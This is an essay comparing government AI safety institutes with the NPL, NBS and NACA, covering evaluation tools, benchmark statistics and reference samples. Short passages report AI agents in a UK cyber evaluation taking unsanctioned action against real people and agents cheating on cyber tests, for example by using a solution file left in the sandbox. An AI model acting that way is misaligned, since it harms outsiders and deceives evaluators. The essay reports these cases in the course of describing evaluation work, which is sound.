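# Government AI safety institutes compared with earlier state engineering laboratories

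## What the older laboratories and the AI institutes were set up to do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and develop ways of testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The institutes cooperate with the companies that build the models, write guidance on testing, and share what they learn with officials and developers, and part of it with the public. Some have since dropped "safety" from their titles, but the general name still describes what they do.

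Governments ran technical laboratories for the benefit of industry long before they set up AI institutes. Between 1900 and 1958, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) and the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) published test methods, tables of properties and experimental results that engineers in any firm could use. These laboratories had little power to compel anyone, so their results mattered only as far as engineers chose to rely on them. The AI institutes are in much the same position. Public engineering knowledge here means openly available methods and data that outsiders can repeat and use when they design or build something. Whether the AI institutes are producing a comparable body of it depends on what they have issued and who has used it.

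### Laboratories for industry, 1887 to 1915

The forerunner was the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, which the German imperial government founded in Berlin in 1887. The electrical manufacturer Werner von Siemens gave the land, and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz became president. One division did basic physics, and the other tested instruments and materials for manufacturers.

British scientists wanted an equivalent, and in 1898 a Treasury committee under the physicist Lord Rayleigh recommended one. NPL was founded in 1900 and run by the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. Its job was to verify instruments, to make and preserve standards of measurement, and to determine physical constants and other numbers that science and industry needed. A maker of thermometers or electrical meters could send in an instrument and get back a certificate stating its errors. Engineering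 firms, shipbuilders and government departments brought larger problems, and NPL published many of the resulting investigations.

Congress created NBS in March 1901 for similar reasons. American makers of electrical equipment had no national body that could calibrate their instruments accurately enough, so some sent their instruments to Berlin. The new bureau took custody of the national standards, tested measuring apparatus, and determined the properties of materials when manufacturers or scientists needed data they could not get elsewhere. Governments, universities and private firms could use it. It issued certificates, a scientific bulletin, and circulars that explained measurement methods in practical terms. Before long it also issued reference samples, which were materials with certified properties that a laboratory could use to check its own work.

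A published method for testing cement, or a table of a steel's strength at different temperatures, helps everyone who builds with the material, including firms that never dealt with the laboratory, while a certificate helps only the owner of one instrument. The case that NPL and NBS made public engineering knowledge therefore depends on their methods and tables, not on the number of certificates they signed.

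NACA was founded later, in 1915, to meet a narrower need. In *Model Research*, a history of the committee, Roland (1985) traces it to American aviation enthusiasts who were embarrassed that Europe had overtaken the country where powered flight began. In the twelve years between the Wright brothers' first flight and NACA's founding, France, Germany and Russia acquired aeronautical laboratories, while Britain used its existing laboratory, NPL. In 1909 the British government appointed an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics to supervise investigations at NPL and advise on the scientific problems that the army and navy met in building aircraft. The Americans later adopted the idea and most of the name for NACA.

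A 1911 plan to put an aeronautical laboratory at the National Bureau of Standards, under the Smithsonian Institution, collapsed. Navy officers objected that their tank for testing ship models could do much of the work, and the army declined to leave the subject to the navy. Two campaigners then described what a laboratory should produce. Albert Zahm, a professor of mechanics, wrote in 1912 that its staff should supply engineers, inventors and manufacturers with "physical constants, laws, formulas, and empirical data of substantial and permanent value". Captain W. Irving Chambers, the navy's adviser on aviation, wanted it to do both "experimental verification", meaning tests requested by manufacturers, flying clubs or inventors, and "experimental research", meaning systematic investigation of old and new ideas to find laws and formulas for general use.

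Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in March 1915 for the "scientific study of the problems of flight with a view to their practical solution". It reached its clients, the military air services and aircraft manufacturers, largely in writing. By 1958 it had published more than 16,000 reports, which aeronautical engineers in the United States and abroad sought out.

Roland is also wary of NACA's reputation. The officers and firms who knew the committee's work best depended on it, so they had good reason to praise it in public and keep their misgivings private. Industry had no place on its early councils but eventually dominated them. Testimonials to NACA are therefore weaker evidence than a record of a particular designer using a particular report.

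### The AI institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives an early history of the AI institutes, with a "first wave" made up of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which date from 2023 and 2024. All three were technical bodies inside government, set up to work on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues sort their work into three functions, with evaluations central to all of them: research, which includes experiments on models and on ways of testing them; standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that influence how companies and governments behave; and cooperation, meaning liaison between governments, industry and outside scientists.

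An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and many evaluations consist of running one. The institutes are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, used "frontier" in roughly that sense in their joint declaration. A model can fall well behind the frontier within months, whereas NBS could expect a grade of steel it measured to be on sale ten years later.

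*Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the steps of a fairly simple evaluation. Staff worked with other parts of government to write questions that asked for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded and repeated the questions to build a larger set, ran it on a variety of models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial help would point to weak refusal training. The staff acknowledge that the test covered only text, made one attempt at each question, and measured only whether the models complied. It could not show whether the advice would have helped a criminal.

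Harder evaluations give the model tools and a simulated computer network, or have specialists probe it for the most it can do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability. Elicitation may require better prompts, extra attempts, or further training, and two teams that put different amounts of effort into it can reach different conclusions about what the same model can do.

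The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. Its stated mission, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The department noted that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that some tests required secret knowledge that only governments held. The institute would therefore run its own evaluations, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. It would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Ministers also promised that it would "make its work available to the world".

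The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, as part of the reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It hopes to have an effect by briefing officials, turning findings into international protocols, and working as an independent technical partner to developers. It publishes much less than was promised in 2023. In its research agenda, the institute states that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and it omits the details of its work on dual-use science, meaning scientific capabilities with both civilian and weapons uses.

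**The United States.** The American institute is part of one of the older laboratories, NBS, which was renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had too long been used as a guise for "censorship and regulations".

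The new mandate made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. Its tasks included:

- writing guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helping industry to develop voluntary standards;
- making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons;
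- assessing foreign systems, including a search for back doors and other covert behaviour;
- representing American interests against what the department regarded as burdensome foreign regulation.

The first of these tasks would have looked familiar at NBS in 1901. The others belong more to national security and trade policy.

The body received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. An executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), had directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) follows that change inside NASA. The center's mandate hardly changed, and the list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super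 Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is the simplest label for the body across all three names.

CAISI does much of its testing before a model is released to the public. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support tests in classified settings. CAISI's publication record is mixed. It had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to an Associated Press story relayed by 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, but that month NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guidance document to public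 comment. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help.

In November 2024, CAISI founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links national institutes and offices. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members aim to strengthen the science behind evaluation, and in February 2026 they published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had left open.

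Japan established its institute in February 2024 to run evaluations and develop standard procedures. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre. Unlike these bodies, the EU AI Office, which dates from early 2024, also enforces law. Araujo and colleagues count evaluation of general-purpose models among its core activities. Aircraft designers used NACA's tables because the data were good, but a developer may follow the Office's codes of practice to satisfy a regulator.

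### Vincenti's account of engineering knowledge

NACA's founders meant it to serve designers. UK AISI's founders meant it to serve mainly governments, with developers as partners, and CAISI's mandate combines help for industry with intelligence about foreign products. An account of what designers need to know helps in comparing what such different bodies have produced. The fullest one comes from Walter Vincenti, an engineer who produced some of that knowledge himself. He worked for NACA from 1940 to 1957, then taught at Stanford and became a historian of technology.

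Vincenti disputed the common view of engineering as applied science, in which scientists discover laws and engineers merely apply them. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti said that practice typically runs ahead of theory. Thermodynamics, for instance, began with attempts to explain and calculate the performance of existing steam engines. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001), a later talk, distinguishes science from engineering by their goals. Engineering research may use the same experiments and mathematics as science, but its purpose is to help design, make or operate something, whereas scientists seek knowledge for its own sake.

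The talk's main example is a set of wind-tunnel tests from 1946 to 1948 on a family of 19 wings at supersonic speed. A new theory by Allen Puckett of Caltech predicted that a triangular wing would have unusually low drag if the ridge at its thickest point lay well forward. Vincenti's group built one wing with the ridge 20 per cent of the way back from the leading edge and another with the ridge at 50 per cent. The wing with the forward ridge had more drag. Puckett's theory left out friction. The forward ridge reduced the drag due to pressure, but it also made the flow next to the surface turbulent over about three quarters of the wing. Turbulent flow causes more friction than smooth flow, and the added friction outweighed the reduction in pressure drag.

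For designers, the useful result was a warning about how far to trust Puckett's formula. Vincenti, though, thought the tests mostly showed where more research was needed before the theory could become a design tool.

In his 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Vincenti divided the knowledge that designers draw on into six categories. The examples in the table are from aircraft.

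| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design concepts | How a device works, and the layout that designers normally start from | A fixed wing holds the aircraft up while an engine drives it forward |
| Criteria and specifications | Numbers that turn a general aim into a target | "Easy to fly" becomes a range for the force a pilot must apply to the stick in a turn |
| Theoretical tools | Mathematics and concepts for calculating performance | A formula for the lift of a wing section of given shape |
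| Quantitative data | Measured values that theory cannot supply, or not accurately | William Durand and Everett Lesley's propeller measurements at Stanford, 1916 to 1926 |
| Practical considerations | What people learn on the shop floor and in service, often without writing it down | How to set a rivet flush in thin aluminium sheet |
| Ways of working | Procedures, habits of thought and judgement | Splitting an aircraft into wing, engine and undercarriage, then revising each as the others change |

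The categories fit AI development reasonably well. A threshold for how much help a model may give a novice with a dangerous task is a specification. Guidance on running an evaluation is a way of working. A model's benchmark score is quantitative data, although developers can learn little from it unless something connects it to how they built the model.

This scheme is biased toward NACA. Vincenti based it largely on aeronautics from the years when NACA was at its height, so NACA's output is bound to fit it. An institute that gave a minister timely warning of a new danger would have done what its founders wanted, but might score nothing. The scheme can settle whether the institutes have produced engineering knowledge, but not whether they have been worth having.

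### Four questions for each record

Direct comparisons between the AI institutes and laboratories such as NACA or NBS appear rare. Araujo and colleagues compare the institutes with one another and note critics' worries about overlap with existing standards bodies and closeness to industry. These worries concern how the institutes fit into government. Judging their engineering output requires examining the records themselves and asking of each whether others can repeat the work, whether it is organised by variables that a builder can change, whether it is open, and whether people use it in design.

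The wing tests show what an outsider needs to repeat an experiment. To find where the flow was smooth and where it was turbulent, Vincenti's group used a method that W. E. Gray of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment had published in 1946. They coated a wing with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, and dusted the surface with talcum powder, which stuck where the coating was still wet. Turbulent air dries a surface faster, so the powder marked the smooth flow. Gray had worked at low speeds, and the group took about a month to adapt his technique to a supersonic tunnel, but Vincenti needed only Gray's report, which was in the laboratory library. An AI evaluation documented to the same standard would include its tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. An outsider would also need the same version of the model, which a company can withdraw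 at any time.

Design data is organised by variables, unlike a ranking. An aircraft designer can move the ridge of a wing, so a curve of drag against ridge position is useful for design. A ranking of finished aircraft by drag would help an airline choose one but wouldn't show the designer what to change. AI developers can vary the training data, the amount of training, the method of teaching a model to refuse, the tools it may use and the monitor that watches it. An evaluation could guide the next model if it changed one of these and held the rest steady. One that reports only how a finished product performed is closer to Chambers's "experimental verification".

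Openness is harder to judge fairly, because the institutes have reasons for secrecy that did not apply to a table of steel strengths. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself help someone make one, and developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, until the scores are a poor measure of a model's abilities. These are good reasons to withhold some material, but secrecy still limits who can learn from the work. If UK AISI reports a fault in confidence, the developer may fix it and ship a safer model, but a rival company or a university learns nothing from it.

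The best evidence that research was used in design is a designer who chose differently because of a published result, or a firm that adopted a published method. Citations and downloads are weaker evidence. Results can stay useful after the original product is obsolete, as Vincenti's interview on the Britannia Bridge shows. In Robert Stephenson's railway bridge in north Wales, from the late 1840s, trains ran through enormous iron tubes. Engineers built only a few more like it because the design used too much material and was hard to ventilate. But Stephenson and his colleagues had needed to find out by experiment how thin iron plates buckle under load, and engineers later used what they learned in cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft. Most of the models that the institutes have tested will be obsolete even sooner than Stephenson's design was.

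## Written test procedures, shared tools and reference samples

Anyone repeating a laboratory's test needs a written procedure and a way to check whether they have carried it out correctly. A foundry chemist in the 1900s could use a sound method for measuring the phosphorus in iron and still get the wrong answer because the acid was impure or the filtration was careless. NBS therefore supplied foundries with metal that it had already analysed.

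### Standard samples of iron and steel

The bureau called these standard samples, and the early ones were cast iron and steel of certified composition. To make one, its staff cut a large batch of a single metal into fine chips and mixed them so that every bottle would hold the same material. Several chemists then analysed the chips independently. Once their results agreed closely enough, the bureau issued a certificate listing the percentages of elements such as carbon, silicon, sulphur, phosphorus and manganese.

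Foundries cared about phosphorus because it helps molten iron fill a thin mould but makes the casting brittle. Suppose the certificate for a standard sample of iron gave its phosphorus content as 0.60 per cent. The foundry's chemist weighed out some chips, analysed them exactly as he would a sample from the works, and found 0.66. He already knew what the iron contained, so the error lay in his own work. He would check his balance, replace his reagents, and repeat the analysis until he came close to 0.60. He would then analyse the foundry's own iron, whose composition nobody knew. A foundry and a supplier who disagreed about a shipment could also both analyse the same standard sample to find out whose method was inaccurate.

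The scheme worked because bottled iron chips keep their composition for years, and because the chemists who certified the figures had no stake in the foundry's result. NBS needed a range of samples, since a chemist who measured cast iron accurately might still mismeasure a steel with a tenth as much phosphorus. It also had to certify a new batch whenever an old one ran out.

### A common notation for aerodynamics

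A more basic problem for aeronautical laboratories in the early 1920s was that engineers could not easily read one another's results. *Standardization and Aerodynamics* (Knight, Prandtl and colleagues, 1923) collected complaints from laboratories in Europe and the United States. William Knight, formerly NACA's technical assistant in Europe, wrote that readers met so many different coefficients that they usually put a report aside rather than convert the figures. NPL and the German laboratory at Göttingen used coefficients without units, while American, French and Italian laboratories tied theirs to particular units. Laboratories also disagreed about which line through a wing to use when measuring its angle to the wind.

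The lift on a wing depends mainly on the density of the air (ρ), the speed (V) and the wing's area (S). Engineers can write it as L = CρV²S, where C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. C has no units, so its value is the same in pounds and feet as in kilograms and metres. The rival method used L = KV²S, where K includes the density of the air and so changes with both the density and the choice of units.

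NACA's *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Aerofoils* included conversion factors for air at 15°C and normal pressure. Applied to a wing whose C is 0.40, they give these figures:

| Notation | Coefficient for the same wing at the same angle |
|---|---|
| Dimensionless, British form: L/(ρV²S) | 0.40 |
| Dimensionless, German form: L/(½ρV²S) | 0.80 |
| Kilograms per square metre, speed in metres per second | 0.050 |
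| Kilograms per square metre, speed in kilometres per hour | 0.0039 |
| Pounds per square foot, speed in miles per hour | 0.0020 |

NACA redrew published test results for more than 150 wing sections from American, British, French and Italian laboratories in the British dimensionless form, which it thought the most suitable for international use. It also made charts to help designers choose a section. One plotted each section's lowest drag against its lift-to-drag ratio at a quarter of its maximum lift, and a designer of a fast aircraft looked for the sections farthest from the lower left-hand corner. Another plotted the depth available for the wing's internal beams against maximum lift, for designers who wanted a light, strong wing.

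The Germans had a good argument for the extra half. Ludwig Prandtl, who ran the Göttingen laboratory, pointed out that ½ρV² is the pressure that a Pitot tube, the usual instrument for airspeed, measures directly. His colleague Theodore von Kármán, at Aachen, cared more about eliminating units. A body's resistance depends on the Reynolds number, which combines its size, its speed and the properties of the air, and he thought investigators would have understood surface friction much sooner if they had used dimensionless coefficients from the start. Within a few years NACA had adopted the form with the half, which textbooks still use to define the lift coefficient, and it printed a standard list of symbols in its reports.

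Common notation removed one source of confusion, but NACA still warned readers not to draw close comparisons between wings tested by different laboratories, because each laboratory had its own test methods.

### Inspect and the tools around it

An AI evaluation is largely software, so the program that runs it can serve as its written procedure. UK AISI has published much of its method this way. Its main product is Inspect, an open-source program for writing and running evaluations, which it released in spring 2024.

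The user starts by defining a task, which UK AISI describes as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. In a test of hacking ability, for example, a model might have to find a secret string of text on a simulated company server. The dataset holds the instructions for each such assignment and the correct string. The solver is the procedure that puts the assignment to the model. It can be as simple as sending one question and collecting one answer, but for a hacking test it would more likely be an agent, a loop in which the model issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command.

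The user names the model under test when starting the run, so the same task works on models from different companies. If the model writes commands or code, Inspect can run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them from reaching other machines. UK AISI supports several kinds of sandbox, as well as tools such as web search and commercial coding agents. The scorer then compares the model's answer with the correct string. If the answer is an essay or a plan, another language model can grade it. Inspect saves the whole exchange in a log, which the user can read in a viewer or analyse as data.

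Isolation matters for accuracy, and with AI agents it also matters for safety, because they can act against people outside the test in ways that NBS's steel samples could not. UK AISI disclosed in a 2026 post, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

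As a written procedure, an Inspect task is in one way better than what the older laboratories could offer. Vincenti's group needed about a month to adapt Gray's published method to its own wind tunnel, but an evaluator can download a task and run it the same day, with the original prompts and scoring rule. The model itself is not in the package, and neither are the settings that the first evaluator chose when starting the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators, therefore recommends keeping full logs together with:

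- the version of the model and the company that served it;
- the exact version of the evaluation code;
- the prompt templates, scoring rules and inference settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering.

Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations that UK AISI announced in November 2024, is the closest thing the institutes have to a published collection of test methods. It began with dozens of evaluations, and UK AISI now counts more than 200. Many are well-known benchmarks that other researchers wrote, so the library mainly saves evaluators from programming each one again and introducing mistakes.

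Inspect Scout is a tool for reading logs in bulk. A score alone can hide why a model passed or failed. The model may have failed because it misread an instruction, or passed because it found a solution file left in the sandbox. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Scout can use a language model to search thousands of transcripts for such behaviour, but that model also makes mistakes. The International Network advises evaluators to check this kind of scanner against human judgements on a representative sample.

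In June 2026 UK AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the methods and practices it had developed while testing frontier models. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the release made public "parts of the research stack" behind the institute's evaluations. Later that year the institute published Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

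This is public engineering knowledge that outsiders can inspect, run and alter. It covers tools better than it covers the tests that matter most to UK AISI. A university can use the institute's software, but it can't repeat an evaluation of weapons-related knowledge if the questions are secret.

### Guidance on benchmarks

CAISI has published less software and more guidance. Its main document on procedure is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the intended readers of NIST AI 800-2 as technical staff who evaluate AI at developers, customers or independent testers. CAISI issued the document as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. In July the International Network's guide, which builds on it, still linked to the draft.

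In the draft, CAISI asks evaluators to write down, before testing, how they will use the result, what ability they want to measure, and whether the benchmark measures that ability or only something related to it. They should then design the protocol, run it and look for faults. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that internet access needs particular care because a model may look up the answers. Afterwards, evaluators should put error bars on their scores, share the details of the test, and claim no more than the test supports.

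A chemist's written method for measuring phosphorus specifies the weight of the sample, the strength of the acid and the order of the steps, whereas CAISI mostly leaves the evaluator to choose the settings and record them. It allows this latitude because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another, so identical prompts can make a capable model look weak. The International Network therefore insists on the same scoring rule for every model but lets the prompts vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

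That freedom creates a risk, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The International Network recommends using two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set until they have finished adjusting the prompts. These proportions are a rule of thumb, but the procedure is specific enough for someone else to follow and check.

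Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supported the draft's structure but criticised its focus on capability. The commenters had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task themselves. Two models with the same accuracy can be very different to build with. If a model always fails on the same tasks, engineers can fix those tasks or keep the model away from them, but they can't do either if it fails on different tasks each time. Whether the failures are consistent also affects how much error an evaluator should report.

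### How much error to report

Two models can both score 70 per cent on a benchmark of 100 questions in different ways. One always gets the same 70 right, while the other has a 70 per cent chance of getting each question right on every attempt.

The error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all possible questions of that kind. CAISI and another part of NIST published the report in February as NIST AI 800-3. Unlike 800-2, it is a finished publication.

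Let B be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. Let W be the average variance within a question, meaning how much its results change when it tries the same question again. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard errors are:

- for benchmark accuracy, √(W/nk);
- for generalized accuracy, √(B/n + W/nk).

For the steady model, W is zero and B is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. For the erratic model, B is zero and W is 0.21. In percentage points, the errors come out as follows:

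| | These 100 questions | All questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Steady model, asked once or five times | 0 | 4.6 |
| Erratic model, asked once | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Erratic model, asked five times | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Repeating a question helps with the erratic model, because each attempt gives new information about its odds. The evaluator needs new questions for the steady model, since it only repeats its answers. An evaluator who asked the steady model everything five times and treated the 500 answers as independent would report an error of about 2 points for the broader claim, less than half the correct figure. The 95 per cent interval should run from roughly 61 to 79 per cent, wide enough to cover many of the gaps between rival models on a leaderboard.

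Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Keller and colleagues tested 22 of them on three public benchmarks and used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question about tables, but their success varied more between different table questions, and the average scores showed neither difference.

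NIST advises evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean and to disclose their statistical model and its assumptions. One doubtful assumption is that a benchmark resembles a random sample of all questions of its kind. The error for that wider set is valid only if this is true, but people who write benchmarks usually pick questions because they are interesting, hard or easy to mark, and no formula can correct for that selection.

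The scoring rule can matter even more than the error bars. Suppose an evaluator gives the erratic model five attempts at each question and it scores 70 per cent on average. If a question counts as solved when most of the attempts succeed, the expected score is 84 per cent, and if one success is enough, it is 99.8 per cent. The steady model scores 70 per cent under all three rules. The erratic model is the same under each rule, just as the wing was the same in all five notations, but no conversion table can turn one score into another unless the evaluator has published the result of each attempt. Evaluators don't agree on vocabulary either. The International Network had to explain that it uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests, which others call a benchmark.

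### Tests on hidden data

Error bars don't help when a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists among the field's open problems how to detect such overlap and how publishing a benchmark affects later testing.

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, avoids the problem by keeping the data hidden. An organisation with suitable data submits a dataset and a task, a developer submits a model, and NIST runs the model on the dataset. NIST (2026) set out the plan in a road map, published as a first version rather than a draft for comment. The programme is only in the first of four phases, and began with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, and intends to publish scores with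 measures of uncertainty.

All three tests involve looking at images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons, 10,000 on checking variations in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies. If the genome trials are independent, a measured error rate of 10 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. That precision is of little help in predicting how the model would do on other work, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data or tasks.

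Developers have much less to do under AITE than under 800-2, because NIST does the measuring. They have to accept AITE's rules and make their model work with its interface. The arrangement resembles NPL's certificates for instrument makers. Outsiders can compare the published scores but can't rerun the test. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISI, runs AITE as part of a portfolio of evaluations in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. AITE is therefore better evidence that an older laboratory has extended its work to AI than that the new institutes have produced something comparable.

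### Could a frozen model serve as a reference sample?

Ordinary technical faults can distort an AI evaluation, just as impure acid can distort a chemist's analysis. The company serving a model may use a compressed copy that stores its parameters less precisely, or the evaluator's software may put each question in the wrong format. Either fault lowers the score, and evaluators cannot tell why from the average.

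The International Network suggests trying a few questions first and comparing the result with the developer's reported score. This is the closest thing in the current guidance to a reference sample, but it is a weak check. The developer benefits from a high score and may have used different prompts. The result is also imprecise with so few questions. If a model's true score is 70 per cent, its score on five questions has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a gross fault.

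A commercial model makes a poor reference because its owner can change or withdraw it, and different providers may serve versions under the same name that differ materially in ability. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is more promising. An institute could choose one and publish the file's digital fingerprint, the software to run it with, and every setting. Several laboratories would then run a benchmark on it many times and agree on the expected score, both overall and for each question. An evaluator who ran the same 100 questions five times each should almost always get an overall score within about 4 points of the expected one. If the result were 10 points low, the evaluator would look for a fault, starting with the questions that had unexpected answers.

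A frozen model would in some respects work better as a reference sample than iron chips. A file doesn't run out, and every copy is identical. Publishing the questions does no harm either, because the model can't learn them.

A certified score could still be useful despite the objection that it would have no independent standing. Chemists can measure phosphorus by different methods and converge on the true amount, whereas a benchmark score is defined by the procedure that produces it. But so is Rockwell hardness, and NIST sells steel blocks of certified hardness so that laboratories can check their machines. Wind tunnels offer another precedent. Prandtl, in the collection by Knight and colleagues, described using a ball to judge how turbulent a tunnel's air was. The ball's drag coefficient falls from about 0.24 to about 0.10 at a certain speed, and that speed is lower in more turbulent air.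 W. Margoulis, a former director of the Eiffel Laboratory in Paris, proposed testing a series of standard shapes in every tunnel, and called the resulting tables the tunnel's "finger-prints".

Margoulis wanted a series because one shape would reveal too little, and a single reference AI model would have the same limitation. An old model that fails every task in a hard hacking test would leave much of the scoring untested. Institutes would need reference models of different strengths and would have to replace the strongest often. Suitable candidates exist among open-weight models. UK AISI found in 2026 that recent ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Institutes could not use a frozen model to check elicitation, because staff might reproduce its certified score exactly and still fail to get the best performance from a new model that needs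 different prompts and tools.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have issued such a reference. CAISI clearly has a use for one. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reported that in early 2026 CAISI was looking for companies to host open-weight models and provide "accurate and validated inference services". Inference means running the model to get its answers, and a buyer can validate that service only by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. AITE has already run an open-source model through its three tests, but NIST lists the model only as "Example Model 1", so an outside laboratory can't tell which model to download.

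## Trials in which several laboratories measured the same thing

A reference sample is useful because somebody already knows its true value. In the early days of wind tunnels, nobody knew the true drag of a wing, so a laboratory could check its figure only against those of other laboratories. This is called an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same object to see whether they agree. The aeronautical laboratories' first results conflicted badly, and they needed decades to explain why. The AI institutes have held three joint exercises since November 2024, and their results also conflicted from the start.

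### One wing in several wind tunnels

In the 1920s Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee prepared a model wing for laboratories in different countries to test in turn. The wing measured 36 inches by 6 and had a section called R.A.F. 15, after the Royal Aircraft Factory. Because the laboratories would all test the same model, any difference in their results almost had to come from the wind tunnels or the people running them, and not from small differences between copies, such as a slightly thicker nose or a rougher surface.

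NACA's *Joint Report on Standardization Tests on NPL RAF15 Airfoil Model*, from the end of the decade, gives results from the four American laboratories that took part: NBS, NACA's own laboratory at Langley Field, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the army's McCook Field. The results generally agreed well, with two exceptions. NACA thought known errors in how the testers had worked out and applied their corrections probably caused these, and it concluded that agreement depended more on technique than on the tunnel.

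Corrections remove effects of the test arrangement that an aircraft in flight would not experience. The most troublesome correction was for the model's support. Early laboratories often held the wing at its centre on a metal spindle, which connected it to the balance that measured the forces on it. They could measure the spindle's own drag and subtract it, but this did not correct for the way the spindle disturbed the air flowing over the wing. Leonard Bairstow and his colleagues in Britain found that even their best arrangement left a residual correction of about 20 per cent of the wing's minimum drag. An error that large could easily hide the difference between a good wing and a mediocre one.

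Laboratories learned that, without great care, the same model in the same tunnel would give different results on two different supports. Good agreement between two tunnels that used the same support was, in NACA's words, "disappointingly rare". Many engineers came to distrust all wind-tunnel data, and for years the tunnel did not get the credit it deserved. By the time of the R.A.F. 15 tests, more careful methods and better corrections had made results much more consistent.

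Reid (1924), in *Standardization Tests of N. A. C. A. No. 1 Wind Tunnel*, complained that nobody had yet systematically exchanged a full series of models under standard conditions. Reid therefore measured a set of simple shapes and wings in NACA's five-foot tunnel at Langley, to give other laboratories results to compare with their own.

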